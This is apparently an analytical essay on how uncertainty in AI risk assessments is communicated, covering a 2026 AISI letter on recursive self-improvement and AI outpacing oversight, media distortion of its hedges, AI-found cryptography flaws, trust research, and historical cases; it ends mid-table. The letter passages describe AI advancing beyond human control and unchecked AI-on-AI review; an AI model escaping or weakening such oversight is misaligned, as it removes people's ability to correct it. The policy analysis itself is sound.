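The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that people's beliefs, as well as their words, change with distance from the work. His *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, draws on interviews with many of the people involved. The engineers who built and tested the guidance systems knew the systems' faults and had doubts about them. The most certain people were those who supported the missile programme and relied on its results but had not produced them. Doubt was also high among outsiders who distrusted the programme or preferred a rival weapon, such as the bomber. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

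In AI testing, the evaluators who read the logs would be at the near end of the graph. Ministers and officials who rely on the evaluators would be in the trough, and people who distrust the whole field would be at the far end.

MacKenzie sketched the graph from interviews and did not measure anyone's certainty, so it cannot predict how much doubt a given minister will lose. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen also found exceptions among climate modellers. Some had invested so much in their models that they were less critical of them than scientists in neighbouring fields were. Many were users as well as producers, because they relied on components that other people had built. Developers who have spent a year on an AI model may have similar blind spots.

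It is also hard to tell from a press release whether its writer was more certain of the results than the evaluators were. A press officer may be just as unsure as the evaluators but cut "highly uncertain" to save space.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November, describes the risks of using AI to build AI. AISI's two directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that if nothing changes, AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to *Burnham* (Self, 2026), they also wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

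Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more powerful one, which then develops the next. Inc. Russia reports that they thought using AI in research could greatly speed up progress as early as 2027. They also worried about partial automation. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other models to check the work, and mistakes those models miss could affect the next generation. Companies also use their best models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what the models can do.

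AISI based the letter on three years of its own research, along with data from Anthropic, OpenAI and independent organisations. Inc. Russia reports that Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Each day, the average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays, up from about half a workday at the start of the year.

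Inc. Russia notes that much of this data consists of developers' own estimates. Anthropic explained in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its figure relied on ratings by its own models. Both figures also measure how much work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research. Six days of agent work won't make a researcher six times as fast if some of that work is wrong or not worth doing.

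In METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Scores on capability tests, however, were rising only about twice as fast as before October 2025. The two numbers measure different things, but an official who saw only the first would probably expect much faster progress than the second shows. METR's estimate was also not fully independent, because it used Anthropic's version of a capability index.

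According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), AISI can't force developers to supply better data, and even its access to unreleased models has been under threat.

The directors acknowledged that they did not know when or by how much progress would speed up. Inc. Russia lists three things they thought might slow it: a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. This part of the letter was more cautious than the best outside study of a developer, in which METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic.

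### From the letter to the headlines

Burnham read out the directors' conclusion in full, including the words "highly uncertain", to the House of Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November, and said the situation was not "all doom", as The Straits Times reported. He had also asked the AI Security Institute (AISI) to publish the letter. The four-page document went up on the government's website at 3.24 that afternoon, so anyone who doubted a headline could check it against the letter.

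10 Downing Street's announcement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, mentioned the letter but left out the directors' uncertainty. Self quoted their conclusion in full. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* and Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca* (in Polish) left out the hedge. ABC News carried an Associated Press story that softened it. The table compares each version with the directors' sentence.

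| Version | Kept | Dropped or weakened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham to the committee | The whole sentence | Nothing | "We're at the tipping point" |
| 10 Downing Street | "Could" | "Highly uncertain" | "Dangerous tipping point" |
| The Straits Times (Reuters) | The whole sentence, in the article | "Highly uncertain", in the headline | Nothing |
| Self | The whole sentence, in the article | "Highly uncertain", in the headline | "Dangerous tipping point", quoting Burnham |
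| ABC News (Associated Press) | "Believes" and "could" | "Highly uncertain" became "not certain" | AI "is in danger of speeding beyond human control" |
| ITPro | "Could" | "Believe" and "highly uncertain" | "Soon", in the headline |
| Polish Express | "Could" | "Believe" and "highly uncertain" | Burnham's advisers think AI is close to escaping human control |

The Associated Press changed only a couple of words, but that changed the meaning. Someone who is 95% sure of a claim is "not certain" of it, but isn't "highly uncertain".

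The Straits Times also printed an AI-generated summary above the Reuters article. The summary left out the article's hedge, so anyone who read only the bullet points missed it.

Another phrase changed more. Reuters reported that, according to the letter, the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), which cites Reuters, turned this into a finding that recursive self-improvement "has sped up a lot". That implies self-improvement is already happening, which the wording Reuters reported does not. The site published its version about 35 minutes after the letter went online, with a note that it had checked the story against one source.

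Burnham may have read the letter correctly and still spoken of a "tipping point". He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and AISI had shown him results from a new test of hacking ability. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the test in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50, although AISI had expected it to last for months. A prime minister may reasonably draw a stronger conclusion from all this than AISI drew in its letter, but the public could not easily tell which words were AISI's judgement and which were Burnham's.

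The evidence about the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions lost its qualifications in the same way. Downing Street wrote that investigations were continuing and that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI tools. ITPro called it "a major AI-fuelled attack", presenting the inference as fact.

One of the letter's statements about uncertainty survived much better. Reuters, Self and even Polish Express all reported that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough. The lack of evidence was the news, so an editor could not cut it and still have a sentence. The phrase "though remain highly uncertain" was set off by commas, and its sentence read more smoothly without it.

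### What "believe", "highly uncertain" and "could" told the reader

Even people who read the directors' whole sentence would have struggled to tell how likely the directors thought it was that AI would outpace human control. Taken literally, "could" means only that this is possible. Hardly anyone doubts that, so it would be odd to be highly uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to decide which words to take less literally.

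One reader may conclude that the directors think it will probably happen, perhaps with a 60% chance, but have weak evidence. Another may think the directors see a smaller but still serious chance, say 20%. A third may take the sentence as a polite way of saying that they don't know. All three readings fit the words, and a minister might act differently on each.

The sentence also applies only "on the current course", but readers can't tell what change of course would remove the danger. It gives no date and describes no event that would show the directors to be wrong. British intelligence analysts have to give a probability and a time limit for their judgements, and either would have helped here.

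Using several hedges may also have made it easier to lose one. An editor who deletes "though remain highly uncertain" but keeps "could" may believe the doubt is still in the sentence. If the directors had written "we put the chance at 20–50% by the end of 2027" (the numbers are invented), an editor could still have cut the range, but would have known that something was missing.

The directors may have had no number they could defend, and officials might have spent the next day arguing about a percentage instead of the problem. Still, a wide range would have shown both how worried the directors were and how little they knew.

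Cutting the hedge weakened the directors' case for acting early. They ended the letter by warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". That possibility is a reason to act while the evidence is still poor, especially on modest measures such as the voluntary standards AISI planned to draft. Without the hedge, readers saw a prediction that AI would soon escape control. If that doesn't happen by the end of 2027, they will remember the letter as a false alarm, even though the directors never made that prediction.

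### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anyone could read AISI's missing words in the letter. But when American AI companies found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, they and the government kept secret which systems were affected. That was the most important fact, and people guessed at it.

Before any official announcement, social media was full of rumours that a leading AI company had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, as Mathur (2026) reported on 2 December in *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone*. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic planned to publish research on the security of post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The Reuters report raised the more worrying possibility that the replacement for today's encryption was also broken. Denar relayed the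 story to Macedonian readers in *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој на вештачката*.

On 2 December, three federal offices, including the NSA, saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a notice of its own the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

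Both notices can be true, because a spy agency can store encrypted messages now and read them once it has a working attack. Secrets that must last twenty years may already be at risk even if nobody can break into an ordinary bank account today. The wording did not make this clear, so someone who read only one notice could come away much calmer or much more worried than someone who read the other.

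Industry statements added to the speculation. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum encryption. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet security company, said "there are things worse than" cracking RSA-2048. In *AI #197*, thezvi quoted this remark but put off a full account until the situation was clearer, and meanwhile advised readers to upgrade their encryption, which was sound advice whichever system turned out to be weak.

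In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". According to Anthropic's copy of the statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. OpenAI's version includes the same assurance about the standards. The companies added that the findings were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind much post-quantum encryption. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their researchers' methods and the exact dates of discovery.

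The statement made clear whether post-quantum encryption was safe from these findings, but not what had been broken. The companies did not mention elliptic-curve mathematics, which mattered particularly to bitcoin's owners because it protects their coins. The Rupture Brief reported that bitcoin rose about 3% that day, from $43,300 to nearly $44,700, and had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders may have taken the statement as good news at first and then noticed the omission, but we can't tell from prices alone why people bought or sold.

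Other reports ruled out more of the rumours. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, and also described a sharp fall in bitcoin's price. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid. The agency said the discovery concerned algorithms in current use but that it saw no immediate threat.

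Other accounts left out the researchers. The companies had written that researchers made the discoveries while testing models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, summarized this as the models finding the weaknesses. Mediafax's *Șefa spionilor britanici avertizează asupra unui pericol uriaș* told Romanian readers that, according to the American agencies, the latest models had shown they could get around encryption systems. The difference matters to network defenders. Anyone who stole a model that could break encryption unaided could use it to do the same, but far fewer people could repeat a discovery that also took expert cryptographers.

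The companies had a good reason for saying so little. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that Axios described the problem as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers. Reassurance can also help attackers, because officials who clear four of five suspected systems identify the fifth. Refusing to comment on any of them avoids this, but leaves the owners of all five to assume the worst or ignore the warning.

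## Whether admitting uncertainty or changing advice costs trust

Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on admitting uncertainty, and most found that it caused little or no loss of trust in the source. Officials and press officers often leave uncertainty out because they expect it to make people trust them less. Some ways of admitting uncertainty reduce trust more than others, and a confident statement can lose more trust later if it turns out to be wrong.

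The results are easy to misread because researchers measure different things: whether people trust the source, understand how good the evidence is, or are willing to act on it. A minister who learns that evaluators ran a test only six times should trust the score less. That does harm only if the minister also stops trusting the evaluators or ignores a warning worth acting on.

### Ranges and vague hedges

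*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments, which varied how a short text described the uncertainty around a number. In the first experiment, some of the 1,122 participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, another group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Texts about tigers in India and global temperatures gave similar results.

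The range did not significantly change trust in the number or in the report's writers. The vague sentence lowered average trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale, and trust in the writers from 4.55 to 4.19.

The table combines this experiment with three later ones, with 4,249 participants in total. It gives effect sizes in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the average trust of two groups differs by 0.2 standard deviations, a random member of the more trusting group has about a 56% chance of being more trusting than a random member of the other. At 0.5, the chance is about 64%.

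| What readers saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| A vague sentence | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The team then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly more uncertain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. This was an easy case, since the range was narrow and the readers already thought highly of the statisticians.

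Ranges were less successful at conveying how uncertain a number was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, readers found the number no more or less uncertain. Budescu's readers did respond to width, but he had asked them for numbers rather than a general impression. Most people probably don't know whether 71,000 is a large error in an unemployment figure. An evaluator can help by saying what the range means for the decision, for example that even its lower end is above the previous model's score. Words such as "estimated" and "around" didn't reduce trust, but only because readers didn't notice any uncertainty, so an adviser who writes "an estimated 45%" has not warned the minister that the figure is uncertain.

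*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12.

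The team's second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, is more relevant to evaluators, who often have to describe what may happen next. It included a forecast of 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Giving this wide range did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or in the people behind it. But Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust.

Reviews of the wider literature agree that communicating uncertainty has small effects on trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. The result was the same for the seven studies with the soundest designs, and 23 of the 28 had found no effect individually. However, most of the studies used invented communicators, so participants had no past experience of the source.

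People seem to accept a range because it has limits. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) found that people trusted scientists more when a forecast of sea level rise included a best and worst case, such as one foot and four feet. Trust fell when the scientists added that storms could make the effects worse, which left the worst case open. AI findings are often open-ended too. "Could not rule out" has no upper limit, and neither does a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The AISI directors' phrase "highly uncertain" is also closer to the vague sentence in these experiments than to the range.

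### Disagreement and weak evidence

A range describes doubt about a number, but many caveats in AI testing are about disagreement between experts or the quality of the evidence. The results for ranges may not apply to these caveats.

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review by two Canadian government researchers, reports that people often react badly to disagreement. It describes a study by Iles and colleagues in which participants read conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer. The conflict lowered trust in scientists, more so when researchers or their findings disagreed than when one source changed its guidance. The average harm looks small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and found that disagreement worsened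 people's attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations but did not affect how credible the source seemed.

How experts present a disagreement may matter more than whether they have one. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reports that experts who contradict one another lose credibility compared with experts who agree that the matter is uncertain. This is a reason for all three reviewers of the hospital test to sign one account of where they differ instead of sending the minister rival notes.

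Warnings about weak evidence reduce trust more clearly. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* describes three experiments with 6,489 people. Telling them that the evidence was of low quality made them trust the information less and rely on it less in decisions, and this effect was stronger than the benefit of calling the evidence high quality. An evaluator who writes "our confidence is low, because we tested on one network" should therefore expect readers to give the finding less weight. They should give it less weight, so this is no reason to leave out the caveat. But a reader may take "low confidence" to mean "low risk", which is another reason to state the probability.

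Readers' existing opinions may also matter. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people for and against immigration reacted the same way to uncertainty about migration figures. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that the effect depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. They had predicted that people would trust hedged evidence less when it supported their views. If that prediction is right, a caveat on an alarming test result would disappoint a minister already worried about AI, while a sceptical one might find the evaluators more credible for including it.

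### When the first statement was wrong

Most of these experiments stop after one message, so they can't show what happens when the message proves false. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020 they asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would "significantly drive down the infection rate". The others read that it was 50–70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

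Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Afterwards trust fell in both groups, but it ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower among those who had heard the confident version. That group's willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, although the resulting gap between the groups was not statistically significant. The range was also wrong, since 40% lies outside it, but it seems to have prepared people for a revision. The announcements differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the word "hopefully" helped most.

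Dries, McDowell and colleagues found the same pattern with 800 participants in *When evidence changes*. A fictitious health authority announced that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. Some participants read this as a flat statement, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). Others read that the finding was uncertain, with either no reason given or one of two reasons: few people had received the vaccine, or tracking patients was messy. When later evidence showed a link, trust fell less among those who had read about the uncertainty, and giving a reason did no apparent harm.

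Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising the uncertainty in pandemic projections lowered trust in some contexts, and downplaying it raised support for science-based policy in the short term. Kerr and colleagues report that participants who saw projected deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally than those who saw a single number. Their own study asked only about the people who produced the figure, which may partly explain why its results differed, as may the bitter politics of Covid in America.

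However, the short-term gain from downplaying uncertainty shrank when Kreps and Kriner told people that projections had changed, and in some cases trust fell. In PsyPost's *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust*, Kreps advised scientists to acknowledge that models are simplifications and best estimates.

Warning people that advice may change can also help. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which reminders of changes in Covid guidance, such as the advice on masks in 2020, made experts seem less credible. The damage was smaller when people had first read that such changes are normal and a sign of scientific progress. But general remarks don't always work. In a Spanish experiment by Han and colleagues, a message expressing uncertainty about a flu vaccine lowered trust in the health ministry even when it added that nobody has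 perfect knowledge of health risks. For a provisional AI finding, saying which check is outstanding and when it will finish would probably work better than a general remark, and a note on the finding needs those details anyway.

### Trust and willingness to act

People who trust scientists more are also more willing to follow their advice. Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, tested in Germany whether losing trust makes people less willing to do so. Participants read ten real statements that scientists had made about Covid and learned whether each had turned out to be right. One group saw mostly correct statements and the other mostly incorrect ones, all from the same scientists.

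The incorrect statements lowered trust from 5.0 to 4.3 out of 7 in the first of three such experiments. But across all three, with 3,761 people in the two groups, the statements had no significant effect on whether participants intended to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks or get vaccinated. In the first experiment, people who had seen mostly wrong predictions were slightly more willing to be vaccinated.

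The study shows that a drop in trust on a questionnaire is poor evidence that people will ignore the next warning, but not that errors are harmless. By the time of the experiments, most participants had lived with the pandemic for over a year and may have settled their habits. The wrong statements were about symptoms and waves of infection, not about whether masks or vaccines worked. A minister deciding for the first time whether to delay an AI model has no such habits, and an error about the danger of the previous model would bear directly on the decision.

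### False alarms in weather warnings

Weather forecasters have worried for decades about a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore real alarms after too many false ones. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers have many cases to study.

In a controlled experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, participants received advice on whether to salt roads against ice. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that one group received 45 recommendations to salt, including 29 false alarms (64%), while another received 56, including 38 false alarms (68%). The second group trusted and followed the advice less, though the effect was moderate.

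Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the share of a county's tornado warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether its residents took shelter. People also had little idea what that share was, and those who thought it was high were, oddly, more likely to say they took protective action. These results come from four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, and people may not behave as they say they do.

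*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Casualties are a better measure of behaviour than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the paper's model missed.

Failing to warn can also reduce trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked lower trust in the warning agency to tornadoes people thought it had missed, as well as to its false alarms. An evaluator who avoids every false alarm will eventually fail to warn of a real danger.

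The effect could be stronger for AI warnings than for tornado warnings. Sheltering from a tornado takes less than an hour, whereas the delay in the hospital example cost £50 million. Residents often hear that a tornado struck nearby, so a false alarm can look like a near miss, but an attack that never happened leaves no damage to see. AI false alarms could also be much more common. At the 2% threshold in the hospital example, 49 in 50 delays would look like false alarms, a rate far above those in the weather studies, and nobody knows how officials would respond to it.

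People can judge such a record more fairly when each warning states a probability. If an adviser gives ten separate warnings of a 10% chance, there is about a 35% chance that none of the ten events happens, so that outcome would be weak evidence that the adviser exaggerated. If the adviser had said each time that an attack "will" happen, the same outcome would show that every warning was wrong. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) similarly advises that agencies can reduce scepticism about their warnings by being open.

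### The dispute over urgency

People who warn about AI disagree about how much doubt to express. Some campaigners argue that the hedged language normal among researchers cannot produce urgent political action. They believe that only technical experts will think less of someone who sounds too confident, and that politicians and the public now matter more. They would keep short public statements confident and put the nuance in longer documents.

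*The AI Eval Political Economy*, by Leicht, argues against dramatic warnings. Alarming test results attract attention, but if developers release the models anyway and nothing bad happens, officials get used to ignoring them. Leicht argues that if a model is dangerous now, evaluators should openly call for its developer to stop. If the result shows only where the technology is heading, they should say so, or critics will accuse them of having "cried wolf yet again". Leicht wrote this when OpenAI's o1 was new. Governments have since become more willing to intervene, and the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model, but most alarming results still don't stop a release.

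The two sides disagree partly because they expect different numbers of future warnings. Suppose that a minister acts on 40% of hedged warnings and would act on 60% of confident ones. Suppose also that the predicted attack has a 90% chance of not happening, and that after a failed confident warning the minister acts on only 30% of later ones. Speaking confidently then gains 20 percentage points on today's warning and loses an average of nine (90% of ten) on each later one. The gain exceeds the total loss only if at most two more equally important warnings follow. Confident language may therefore be reasonable for somebody who expects a catastrophe next year, but not for somebody who expects a decade of difficult decisions.

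The experiments only partly support the assumption that confidence produces more action. Kreps and Kriner found a short-term gain, but Batteux and colleagues found that people were just as willing to have the vaccine after the hedged announcement. The evidence supports Leicht's worry about credibility more for trust than for action. People lost more trust in a confident source that proved wrong, but Wingen and colleagues found no effect on intentions, and the tornado studies conflict.

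The campaigners also fail to distinguish hedging about the danger from hedging about the remedy. An adviser can be unsure whether an attack will happen and still be definite about what to do: "There is about a 10% chance of an attack this month. Hospitals should disconnect their old servers tonight." Gretton and Mastroianni cite a Canadian experiment by Markon and Lemyre that slightly supports this approach. Participants read that experts disagreed about a micro-organism in tap water, and they trusted the government marginally more when it called this a potential risk and recommended precautions. Vague hedging about both, as in "the model could pose risks that may need attention", gives a busy minister no reason to act.

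None of the experiments described above used a message about AI, and none recruited ministers, officials or legislators. Members of the public who read a single text from a stranger are poor proxies for a minister who hears from the same adviser every month, can ask what a range means, and may have to answer in Parliament for the decision. Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on how repeated admissions of uncertainty affect trust over time. A minister can also remember an adviser's mistakes far better than most residents can remember their county's false alarms, so confident errors probably reduce trust more in a private briefing than one would expect from studies of the public.

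## Four reassurances and alarms that did not hold up

Unlike experiments, official inquiries can sometimes show how a confident error happens inside a government, because their members read the minutes and question the people involved. Inquiries and courts have examined four well-known cases in which governments passed on expert advice with more certainty than the evidence allowed. British officials reassured the public about diseased cattle, and Italian officials about earthquakes, but both dangers proved real. American officials warned of a flu pandemic, and the British government of Iraqi weapons, but neither danger appeared.

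### BSE in British cattle

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. Two years later the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a small group to assess the danger, including to people. Doctors knew of no human case, but this was weak evidence of safety, since diseases of this kind can take many years to produce symptoms. The group relied mainly on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for more than two centuries with no sign of harm to people who ate them. Nobody had shown that BSE behaved like scrapie, as the comparison assumed.

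In February 1989 Southwood's group reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. It added that "if our assessments of these likelihoods are incorrect, the implications would be extremely serious". Ministers needed both statements, because whether to act depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability.

In November 1989 the government banned cattle brain, spinal cord and some other offal from human food as a precaution. But in public, ministers and officials mostly repeated the reassuring half of Southwood's conclusion. In May 1990 vets reported that a domestic cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE might infect animals that scrapie did not. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the press, and the chief medical officer said that everyone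 could safely eat British beef.

The reversal came on 20 March 1996, when the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the government's advisers thought exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. Within a week the European Union had banned exports of British beef. More than 170 people in Britain have since died of the disease.

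The public inquiry, led by the senior judge Lord Phillips, reported in 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. For years they cited the provisional opinion in Southwood's report as though it were a scientific certainty, and they lost sight of the report's warning. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed when the government changed its position.

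The inquiry also found that the government's precautions were sensible but sometimes late and poorly enforced. Reassurance probably made enforcement worse, because slaughterhouse workers who had heard that beef was safe had little reason to remove every piece of spinal cord.

"Most unlikely" was a defensible judgement given what scientists knew in 1989, and the offal ban was a sensible response to a small chance of a very large harm. Telling people that beef was safe was much harder to defend, particularly after the cat died. If the government had published a list of findings that would change its assessment, infection of a new species would have been near the top, and ministers would have found it harder to continue as before.

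### The L'Aquila earthquake

Italian officials dropped a similar caveat within a few days. Small earthquakes had shaken the central Italian city of L'Aquila for months. The government's advisory commission on major risks met on 31 March 2009 to assess them, according to *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

Seismologists cannot predict when a large earthquake will strike. Most series of small tremors die out, but such a series temporarily raises the chance of a large earthquake. L'Aquila also had a history of destructive earthquakes. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule one out.

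Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told residents something different. In a television interview recorded shortly before the meeting, he said there was "no danger". He reasoned that the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure, according to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*. This is a misunderstanding, because each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. It would take roughly 2,800 tremors of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3.

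De Bernardinis may have got this explanation from his superior, Guido Bertolaso. Rosen (2014) reports that a wiretap released during the trial implicated Bertolaso in planting the idea and in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate case in 2016. The scientists did not publicly correct the explanation before the earthquake.

Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis's reassurances had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. Many local families customarily spent the night outside after a strong tremor. The Independent's *Italian scientists win appeal against manslaughter charge* quotes a lawyer for 11 of about 30 plaintiffs as saying they could prove they had changed their habits.

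In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists (three seismologists, a volcanologist and two seismic engineers) of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. In a 943-page explanation, the judge criticised their "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation" (Physics World). The court found that they had negligently played down the risk, although many people abroad thought it had punished the scientists for failing to predict an earthquake (Mackinnon, 2014).

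Appeal judges cleared the six scientists in November 2014. They upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. A year later Italy's highest court made the scientists' acquittals final and upheld his conviction, Cartlidge (2015) reported.

These verdicts settled criminal guilt, which is a separate question from whether the public received good advice. After the earthquake, the Italian government appointed an international commission of seismologists. In 2011 the commission recommended that authorities regularly tell the public how the probability of an earthquake is changing, even when that probability is low.

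The decision not to evacuate L'Aquila was reasonable. Moving about 70,000 people would have been very expensive, and the most likely result was a false alarm. But a family that sleeps in its car loses only a comfortable night, so sleeping there is worthwhile even when an earthquake is far less likely. Officials could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely, that nobody could rule one out, and that people in old stone houses might prefer to sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor. De Bernardinis instead said "no danger", which gave residents a reason to give up a precaution that many already took.

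### The swine flu programme of 1976

In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu pandemic that most of its advisers privately thought unlikely. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed the decision from files and interviews for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977.

In February 1976 the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, one of whom had died. Later tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus, but investigators found no human-to-human spread anywhere else in the world. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. People under 50 had no specific immunity to the new virus.

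The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody mentioned a number, because they regarded their estimates as personal judgement rather than science. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who also attended, thought a pandemic very likely. Few people there expected one as severe as the 1918 pandemic. The group agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should start making vaccine.

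The danger then seemed to grow as the news moved up through the government, although nobody had found any new cases.

| Date | Source | Description of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most advisers, privately | A 2–20% chance of a pandemic, probably not a severe one |
| 13 March | Memo by David Sencer, the CDC's director | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, with a reference to the deaths of 1918 |
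| 15 March | James Dickson, a senior health official, to the health secretary, David Mathews | Probability "unknown" |
| 15 March | Mathews to the budget director | Projections that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 March | President Gerald Ford to the public | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic, of unknown severity |

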